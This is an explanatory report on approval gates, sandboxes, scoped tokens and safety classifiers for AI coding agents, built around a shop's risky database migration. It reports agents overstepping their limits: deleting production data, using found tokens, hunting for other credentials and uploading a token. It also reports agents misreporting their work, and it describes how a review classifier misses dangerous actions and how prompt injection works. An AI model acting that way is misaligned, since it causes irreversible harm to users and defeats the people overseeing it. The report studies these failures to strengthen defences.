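| PocketOS | Deleted a production volume using a token for web domains | A token that permits only domain changes, and confirmation by the host |
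| Replit | Deleted production data during a code freeze | A separate database for development |
| 48,000 files | Followed links out of a test environment and deleted live files | A sandbox that can't change live files, and a remote backup |
| Anthropic | Deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction | A server rule that protects branches |
| Anthropic | Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | A sandbox in which the agent can't read the token |
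| Anthropic | Attempted migrations on a production database | A login that works only on test databases |

Anthropic distinguishes *overeager* behaviour, where an agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The PocketOS incident looks like both, since the agent was overeager in using a token it happened to find and also mistook a production volume for a staging one. A control that blocks the deletion works in either case, so a team can fix the problem without settling which it was.

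These examples don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Crane's post had over 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier got a reply in a support forum. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unreported, or how many tasks agents completed without one. Anthropic's log depends less on publicity, but the company chose which examples to publish and doesn't say how many sessions they came from.

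### What an instruction can't do

To take invented numbers, suppose an agent does something destructive in one task out of 1,000, and a rule in its instructions prevents 90% of these cases, leaving one in 10,000. If the tasks are independent, a company that gives its agents 10,000 of them still has a 63% chance of at least one destructive action. The rule is worth having, since without it the company would expect about ten, but it can't stop an agent that doesn't follow it. Crane, who had relied on such rules, now calls them "advisory, not enforcing".

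An agent without a login for the production database can't use one to delete the data, even if it forgets the rule to ask first, misreads it or mistakes production for staging. However, the agent must also be unable to obtain permissions it wasn't given. Nobody at PocketOS gave the agent a token for deleting volumes, but there was one in a file. Anthropic describes another agent that ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The software that enforces permissions also has to work, so it is part of the trusted base.

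Claude Code's auto mode is somewhere between the two. A second model, the *classifier*, checks riskier actions before they run and can block them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force-push. The classifier is much better than no check, but it only lowers the chance of harm, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

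### Limiting what the agent can reach

Security engineers follow a principle called *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. For coding agents, this mostly means limiting which logins, tokens, files and network addresses they can use.

**Separate credentials for production.** The shop's agent can develop the address feature on a test database of invented customers, with a password that works nowhere else. The deployment system holds the production password and runs the migration only after a person has approved it. Railway offers a version of this in its restricted environments, where ordinary team members can start a deployment by pushing code but can't read the program's variables, which often include its passwords. An approved migration can still do damage, because the agent's code then runs with the deployment system's powers.

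**Narrow, short-lived tokens.** A Railway token can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. A token for staging alone would have protected PocketOS's production data. But Crane needed a token to manage the domains of live services, and these scopes don't restrict what a token can do within the area it covers. He wants tokens limited by operation as well, so that one for domains can't delete a disk. Railway also lets users log an agent in through the browser, which gives it a short-lived token and leaves none on disk. An expired token in a forgotten file can't be used, but expiry doesn't limit what an agent can do while its token is valid.

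Abdelwahab claims that agents using this browser login can't "go rogue", because Railway gives them a fixed set of tools. That goes too far, because although a fixed set limits what kinds of action an agent can take, the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

A **sandbox** is an isolated environment where the agent's commands can reach only certain files and network addresses. If the developer who lost 48,000 files had given the agent a separate copy of the project and no access to the original, following the junctions would have done no harm. At PocketOS, a sandbox could have hidden the file containing the token or blocked requests to Railway.

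Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, an agent that deploys software to Railway must be able to contact Railway. The sandbox can't block disastrous requests to Railway while allowing useful ones, so the limits on the agent's token have to block them.

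### Confirmation by the service

Some agents need powerful permissions. For these agents, the service that performs the action can require a person's confirmation first. This protects every route to the action, including the use of a forgotten token or a script that the harness failed to interpret. Railway's delay failed at PocketOS because it covered deletions on the website but not the route that the agent used.

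Crane proposes that services require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name would be too weak, because it slows a person down but an agent can easily read the name and type it. A text message or an email works only if the agent can't access the phone or inbox that receives it. The safest version holds the request until a person approves it from an account that the agent can't use.

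Railway already has something similar for changes made on its website. It collects them into a list for a person to review and applies them only after that person presses "deploy". Railway's own agent must also submit destructive changes for review. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions, but when Abdelwahab wrote, it covered only two, which concerned public domains and network connections, so it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

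For requests like the one PocketOS's agent sent, Railway chose a delay instead of a confirmation. Every volume deletion now takes 48 hours to become final, and the customer can cancel it until then. The delay interrupts nobody, but somebody has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (2026), a customer asked about a deleted project after the window had closed, and a Railway employee replied that it was "past recovery".

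The delay also covers only what Railway itself deletes. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same help as PocketOS. Railway answered that the cases were very different, because it keeps safeguards for deleted volumes. The migration that removes the shop's old address column is also a command inside the database, so a delay on deleting volumes would not save the flat numbers. The deployment system has to require approval before it runs that command.

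## Do people notice dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Requiring approval for the shop's migration protects the flat numbers only if the approver notices that the migration would lose them. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands may not read the next one. Engineers call this decline in attention *approval fatigue*.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a safeguard that sends a person five actions a day to approve with one that sends 500. The second may be less safe, because every routine prompt uses up attention that the person will need for the dangerous one.

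### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

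The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
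|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds very little to the classifier's protection.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The study also omits the share of routine commands that each reviewer blocked. A fair comparison needs that number, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command.

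The testers were also working on someone else's code, and the shop's owner, whose customers' addresses are at risk, might read more carefully. But real projects have deadlines, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

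The study's biggest limitation as evidence about approval gates is that it measured frequent prompts. The 13.6% figure doesn't show how carefully someone who gets only one request a month would read a request to delete a column of customer data.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence about their attention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one action in 1,000 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They probably rejected many of these because they wanted a different design, not because they had spotted a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people read and object when they can judge what they are looking at.

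Most permission prompts are much harder to judge than a plan. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt is a single-line raw command, which gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the script do anything. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

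Many people avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Without a classifier, these users would realistically have no review.

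Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

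### People do better in an independent study

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

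People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven unwanted ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts concerned an unwanted action. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed.

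For a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and asked for approval of the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These people saw fewer prompts but did no better, approving 46% of the unwanted actions. A third group set their own rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions the assistant asked them about.

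All three groups reported a strong sense of control. The study was a short simulation by a single author, and participants had nothing real to lose and little time for fatigue to build up. It still suggests that showing fewer prompts isn't enough to make people notice what is wrong.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) connects agent approvals to older research on how people rely on machines, including Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and *alarm fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. Approval prompts encourage both, because the agent has already proposed the action and nearly every prompt is for a harmless action. The paper adds that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The shop's owner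 can't tell from the delete command whether deleting the old column is safe, because that depends on whether an earlier step copied the flat numbers.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the action before deciding again.

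Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might contain false justifications, such as that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a file was the agent's to delete. It also removes the results of commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can hide instructions there to take over an agent (*prompt injection*). When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. A version that received only the commands, without the user's messages, caught the most, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

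If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, because the classifier's input leaves out the results. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier a few facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode.

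### How often the classifier is wrong

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. The complete system's 17% miss rate comes from nine of only 52 overeager actions, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 9\% \text{ to } 30\%$$

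The true rate could be even further off, because the 52 cases weren't a random sample. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The miss rate in the August experiment was 11%, as Willison also notes. That rate is within the March interval and was measured on different commands, so it doesn't show that the classifier improved. Better evidence of improvement comes from tests by Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set Anthropic never saw, combined.

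Independent tests have been less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with several similar jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions and blocked 20% of the safe ones. It missed so many unsafe actions partly because edits inside the project skip the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be hard.

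In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured harm across whole tasks. In October results, 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval. That is a modest benefit, but the comparison is inexact because the classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, and the runs without approval used a different harness.

Wu and colleagues attribute the misses to such reviewers reading a command's text without seeing its effects. Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the copy. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from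 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command.

When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier and used the same reviewing model, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, where the user asked the agent to run a tool with hidden harmful code, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. But a trial run can't safely include actions that have effects outside the copy it runs in, such as sending an email or making a payment.

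### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

A low rate of false alarms can still produce more false alarms than real ones when danger is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | Safe actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average in the August study | 8.6 | at most about 300 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 9.5 | at most about 300 |
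| Classifier, March tests | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.0) | 40 |
| Classifier, August study | 1.1 | not published |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 8.1 | about 2,000 |

These rates come from different test sets, so the table shows what each would mean in practice but doesn't rank them fairly. The limit of 300 comes from everyday use, where people reject 3% of prompts, some with good reason. The last row uses the results of Ji and colleagues, whose requests were much more ambiguous than those in ordinary work.

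With the March figures, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which about eight are dangerous. Sending only those 48 to a person seems a good use of attention, since one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, but if the person can overrule the classifier, some dangerous actions will get through. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the unwanted actions that the model had passed on to them. At that rate, they would let through nearly four of the eight, raising the total missed from 1.7 to about 5.5. Developers reviewing serious commands might do much better, but they can't catch the 1.7 that the classifier allowed, because they never see them.

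### People, classifiers or both

The best argument for keeping human approval is that users have information the classifier lacks. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier was wrong about what the user had agreed to, which the user would know. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. But staying careful through hundreds of prompts is difficult, and few of the testers checked even one carefully.

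One argument for replacing the prompts with a classifier is that it doesn't get tired, while many users have already stopped reviewing commands. Even a classifier that misses 30% of dangerous actions is a large improvement over a user who approves everything. But it may misclassify the same kind of request for every customer, whereas different people overlook different things.

A third option is to let classifiers handle routine actions and ask people only about the few that could do serious, lasting damage. Anthropic also recommends this, advising users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves even as it makes auto mode the default.

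The case for dividing the work this way depends on people paying more attention to rare, serious requests than to routine ones. That is plausible, and the high rejection rate for plans gives it some support, but none of these experiments tested it. The results from Yan's second group suggest that fewer prompts alone may not help, so the content of the request probably matters too.

If the classifier chooses which actions people review, they also never get to correct it when it marks a dangerous action as safe. A fixed rule in the deployment system avoids this. If every migration that deletes customer data needs the owner's approval, the shop's migration will wait for the owner even when the classifier marks it as safe.

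## What should a human sign-off contain?

A fixed rule can make the shop's migration wait for the owner, but the owner can judge only what the request shows. A poor request for deleting the old address column might be one line:

> The agent wants to run `python migrate.py --final`. Allow?

It doesn't tell the owner which database the script will change or what it will delete. A good request for the same deletion answers those questions and several others:

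| Part | What the owner reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete the column `address` from the table `customers` |
| Target | The live database, using `migrate.py` from commit `4f9c2e1` |
| Predicted effect | In a trial on a copy made at 09:00, the script deleted 4,800 addresses and changed nothing else |
| Possible permanent loss | 300 of these addresses have a flat number that is missing from the new table. The only other copy is last night's backup, which nobody has tested |
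| Evidence | All required tests passed on this commit. The other 4,500 addresses match the new table |
| Not checked | Whether the monthly courier report still reads the old column |
| Safer alternatives | Copy the 300 flat numbers and compare again, or keep the column for another month |
| If nobody answers | The request expires at 17:00 and the column stays |

The owner should refuse this request and choose the first alternative. The test results alone would have suggested approving it.

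A good sign-off request is short enough to read in a minute. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital and media regulator, IMDA, recommends brief requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs or raw data. It cites CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which explains complex commands in plain language. For a long database command, CodeBuddy tells the user that the command will make a compressed backup and won't change the original.

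An explanation like this helps only if it is true, and agents often misreport their own work, so the harness should fill in as much of the request as it can. It can take the effects from a trial run and the evidence from the completion gate's log. It can also list required checks that have no result, but the courier report is in the request only because somebody knew about it. The agent can suggest alternatives if the request labels them as the agent's.

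### Judging effects instead of commands

Much of this information can be produced automatically, as it is in Caper, Wu and colleagues' system for testing commands in isolation before approving them. During the trial run, Caper keeps the network off, records the command's requests to the operating system, and withholds the output from the agent.

Caper uses that recording to compile a report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and any passwords the command read. Caper also states in the report what it left out. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full recording. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes the command already made, so the command does not run again. If the reviewer refuses, Caper undoes the changes and tells the agent why.

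To test whether the report helps, the team built 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. A good reviewer should block the dangerous version and allow the safe one.

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
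| No review | 71.6% | |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed text | 13.7% | 2.9% |

The reviewer caught more harm when given a prediction but still blocked most of the safe twins, whereas with an observation it blocked almost none of them. In the last row, which leaves out the changed text, an overwritten file appeared only as a file whose size had changed, and the reviewer missed more of the damage.

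With Caper in its own harness, 6.7% of the 682 tasks from the comparison with auto mode ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. The team ran each task only once per system, and neither set included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

The reviewer in all these experiments was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Nobody has tested whether people decide better with such a report, and a person might skim it. Even among models, the benefit depended on the reviewer. When a weaker model received the observed effects, it blocked 4.9% of safe twins instead of 53.9%, but 34 dangerous tasks ended in harm instead of 26.

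### One action on one state

Suppose the agent copies the missing flat numbers and sends a new request showing that all 4,800 addresses now match. The owner approves it at two o'clock. At half past two, a colleague imports 200 more addresses from a spreadsheet, but only into the old column. At three, the deployment system deletes the old column and the 200 addresses with it.

Nobody in this example was careless. The owner's decision was right for the database as it was at two o'clock, but the deletion ran at three, after the database had changed. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a fact changes after someone checks it but before a program relies on it.

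An approval should therefore cover one action on one state of the system. Write $a$ for the approved action, $s$ for the state on which the owner based the decision, and $t_{\max}$ for the expiry time. The deployment system may carry out action $a'$ in state $s'$ at time $t$ only if

$$a' = a \quad\text{and}\quad s' = s \quad\text{and}\quad t \le t_{\max}$$

and only if it hasn't already used the approval. If the action or the state changes, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again. This also applies if the owner edits the command before approving it, because the trial run tested the old command.

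For code, $s$ can be the hash of a commit. Every order changes a live database, so an approval tied to the whole database would lapse within minutes. The state should include only the facts that the decision depended on, which here are the addresses and the result of the comparison. Just before the deletion, the deployment system can lock the table so that the addresses cannot change, compare the two sets again, and delete the column before releasing the lock. Caper instead keeps the exact result that the reviewer judged, but this works only for changes inside its isolated environment.

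Existing tools follow this rule to varying degrees. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says that new commits cancel an approval from its AI reviewer, just as they cancel a person's. Whether they cancel a person's approval depends on a setting that teams should check. Under Tencent's defaults for CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Permanent permission is convenient for routine commands but would be unsafe for the shop's migration, because `migrate.py` could change after the owner judged it and still have permission to run.

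Expiry protects against changes that nobody thought to include in $s$. For example, a customer's complaint may give the owner a new reason to keep the old addresses. The harness should treat a request that expires unanswered as refused. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers a new kind of action. Railway's 48-hour delay has the opposite default, since a deletion goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Refusing can do harm, for instance if a leaked key stays active overnight, so urgent requests need a second person who can answer them.

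### What current products require

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined what the makers of four coding agents say about approvals. They searched 121 documents on the agents, GitHub's controls and the providers' terms for mechanisms that stop work until a check is done. They found 15, including some automatic checks. Vendors describe 13 of these as mechanisms that customers can turn on, turn off or, with permission, bypass.

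| Approval | When it applies |
|---|---|
| A person must review and merge a pull request by GitHub's Copilot agent | Always, with no switch in the documents studied |
| A person must approve each deployment to Devin's own hosting service | Whenever that service is available |
| A person must allow GitHub's automated workflows to run on the Copilot agent's code | By default, but administrators can turn it off |
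| Named reviewers must approve a deployment on GitHub | Only if the team sets it up |
| A person must retry a blocked production migration in Claude Code | In auto mode |
| Cursor's agent may approve low-risk pull requests | If the customer allows it and sets a maximum risk |
| GitHub's AI reviewer may approve pull requests | If administrators allow it |

The last row comes from GitHub's 1 September announcement, which came after Farrag and Saber had collected their documents. Administrators can limit this AI reviewer to certain files, so a team could let it approve documentation but not migrations. Its approval is a second model's opinion and shouldn't count as human sign-off.

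GitHub's rule is stricter: its coding agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who asked for the work can't approve it either. Otherwise, a person could approve a change they had an agent write, as if it were someone else's. So if the shop's repository requires an approval, the owner who requested the address feature needs a second person to give it. However, Farrag and Saber note that GitHub also offers an "agent merge" feature, in which a Copilot session merges a pull request on a user's instruction once GitHub's rules allow it.

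The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and it studies documentation, not what teams do. For nine of the 15 mechanisms, no vendor fully states the default, so the paper infers it. One of the nine is the optional rule that cancels a person's approval after new commits, which the paper infers is off by default.

### What official guidance asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the same article, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

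However, Farrag and Saber point out that the Act doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk systems. The two articles are a sensible standard for choosing an approver, but they don't require the shop to have one.

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones. It also recommends defaults that fail safely, and says that agents should not delegate permissions without an expiry time and a record of who granted them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies want human approval for actions such as deleting critical records.

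This advice for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry isn't law. The agencies don't treat approval as enough to make high-stakes use safe, since they also tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. In a June addendum to the Australian government's AI standard, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) asks government agencies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

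IMDA's framework gives the most detail about the approval itself. It lists permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments as irreversible actions that may need approval. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for approving or refusing. The framework also says approvers should know the subject, and warns that people who build software entirely through an agent may be unable to judge the code. The shop's owner can decide whether the flat numbers matter, but may need an engineer to judge whether the comparison was sound.

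IMDA suggests measuring how often approvers refuse and how quickly they answer, to find out whether they are paying attention. A high approval rate, such as the 97% in Claude Code, is weak evidence of inattention. A better test would be to occasionally include a request that the approver should refuse, with the action disabled, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts.

### Does a sign-off only move the blame?

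A company could add an approval button mainly to have someone to blame. If the flat numbers disappear, the company can point out that the owner clicked "approve". Farrag and Saber link this risk to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, where the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, even though Cursor also sells a feature that evaluates pull requests and approves them. The user is still responsible when that feature approves a pull request, but the approval doesn't show that the user checked anything.

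The objection is right about the one-line request, because an owner who sees only `python migrate.py --final` can't reasonably be held responsible for the lost flat numbers. With the longer request, each person can be held responsible for what they controlled. The owner is responsible for accepting a loss that the request described. The engineers who built the trial run are responsible for a wrong prediction, and whoever sends the owner 500 requests a day is responsible for the lack of time to read them.

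Resolving a dispute about a sign-off after a failure requires a record of the decision and of the request exactly as the approver saw it. Farrag and Saber found no such record in the documentation. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they assessed, and the entry expires after 180 days. Claims that something is missing from documentation are easy to get wrong, and other readers refuted five of the eight that the study originally made. The study also examined no disputes, so it can't show how often a missing record matters.

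A stored request shows whether the owner was warned about the 300 flat numbers, but it can't prove that the owner read it. If a written reason is compulsory, the owner may just write "looks fine". The owner also needs the power to refuse. If the company punishes people for delaying a release, even a perfect request leaves the owner little choice, and the managers who set that policy share responsibility for the result.

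## How strict should the gates be for a given change?

A trial run, a comparison of 4,800 addresses and an expiry time are worth the trouble before someone deletes customer data, but correcting a typo on the help page doesn't justify that much effort. A team therefore needs several levels of strictness and a rule for choosing between them.

### What each mistake costs

| | Gate too strict | Gate too lax |
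|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Every small edit triggers a long run of checks | Agents build on faulty code and have to redo the work |
| Wrong decisions | The gate rejects correct work | The gate accepts false completions |
| Work that no program can check | Tasks stay open indefinitely | Tasks close although nobody has judged the result |
| People's time | Developers wait for reviewers | Developers trace faults and repair the damage |
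| Habits | People switch the gate off | People stop believing "done" and recheck everything by hand |

Loosening a gate so that it blocks fewer correct changes often lets more faulty ones through. Wrong tests blocked correct programs in Sion and April's verifier study, but sound tests can also fail at random, for instance because a machine is slow. Running a suite up to three times and accepting any pass keeps most random failures from blocking a change, but it also gives a real fault that appears in half of all runs an 87.5% chance of getting through. Faults in the timing of payments are often intermittent.

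A check is worth running if the loss it prevents is larger than the cost it adds:

$$qL > c + fr$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the change has a fault this check would catch, and $L$ is the loss from that fault. Running the check costs $c$, and with probability $f$ it blocks correct work, which costs $r$ to sort out. Suppose a check costs €2 to run and has a 1% chance of causing a €50 delay, so it costs €2.50 on average. If 1% of changes have a fault it would catch, the check saves an average of 5 cents per change when the fault is a typo that would cost €5, and €200 when it is a payment fault that would cost €20,000.

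Nobody can estimate $L$ well for data that the shop could never recover. For irreversible actions, it is safer to set the rule in advance than to repeat this calculation each time.

### Where changes get stuck

Code review has also become a bottleneck outside Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

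The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same developers.

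Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms can expect.

In April 2026, the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. Half an hour of an engineer's time usually costs more, so it makes sense to run the automatic checks before asking a person to review the change.

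A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that AI tools increase coding activity much more than software releases. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three types of tool (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Four app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

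Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Write $\theta$ for the weight of the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$ for how easily it can replace human effort. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited output from the previous stage can multiply the next stage's output by at most

$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

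The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which give a limit of about 1.59. The next stage can therefore grow by only about 59%, however fast a tool writes code, unless something also speeds up the human work there.

The model is highly simplified, as its creators say, and the study did not time any reviews. Some developers may have had no reason to release more often. The data cover only public repositories. He and colleagues have more direct evidence that review was the obstacle, but it comes from a single company.

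In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to find out where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. In the shop, agents and ordinary software could prepare nearly all the evidence for a sign-off, so the owner would only have to make the decision.

### Sorting changes by risk

Meta already merges some changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which first sorts each change by who or what wrote it. A statistical model then ranks the change by its risk of causing a production incident, a language model reads the code, and RADAR merges the change if the remaining automatic checks pass.

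The threshold depends on the source of the change. A change written by a person normally qualifies only if it ranks among the safest 5%. The threshold is the safest 20% for most AI-generated changes and the safest 50% for AI tasks with a strong safety record. Such a task can get a looser threshold than a person because it makes one narrow kind of change, such as removing unused code, and has had no incidents in the past 60 days. RADAR never automatically merges changes from AI tasks with "test" in their names, because a person should oversee changes to the tests.

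RADAR has merged over 331,000 changes. They led to production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and the team reverted them a third as often. RADAR picks the safest changes, so these figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Incidents would then be 13.5 times rarer among the unflagged changes than among the flagged ones, even if both groups got the same review.

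The shop could use four tiers:

| Change | Worst likely result | Evidence for the completion gate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
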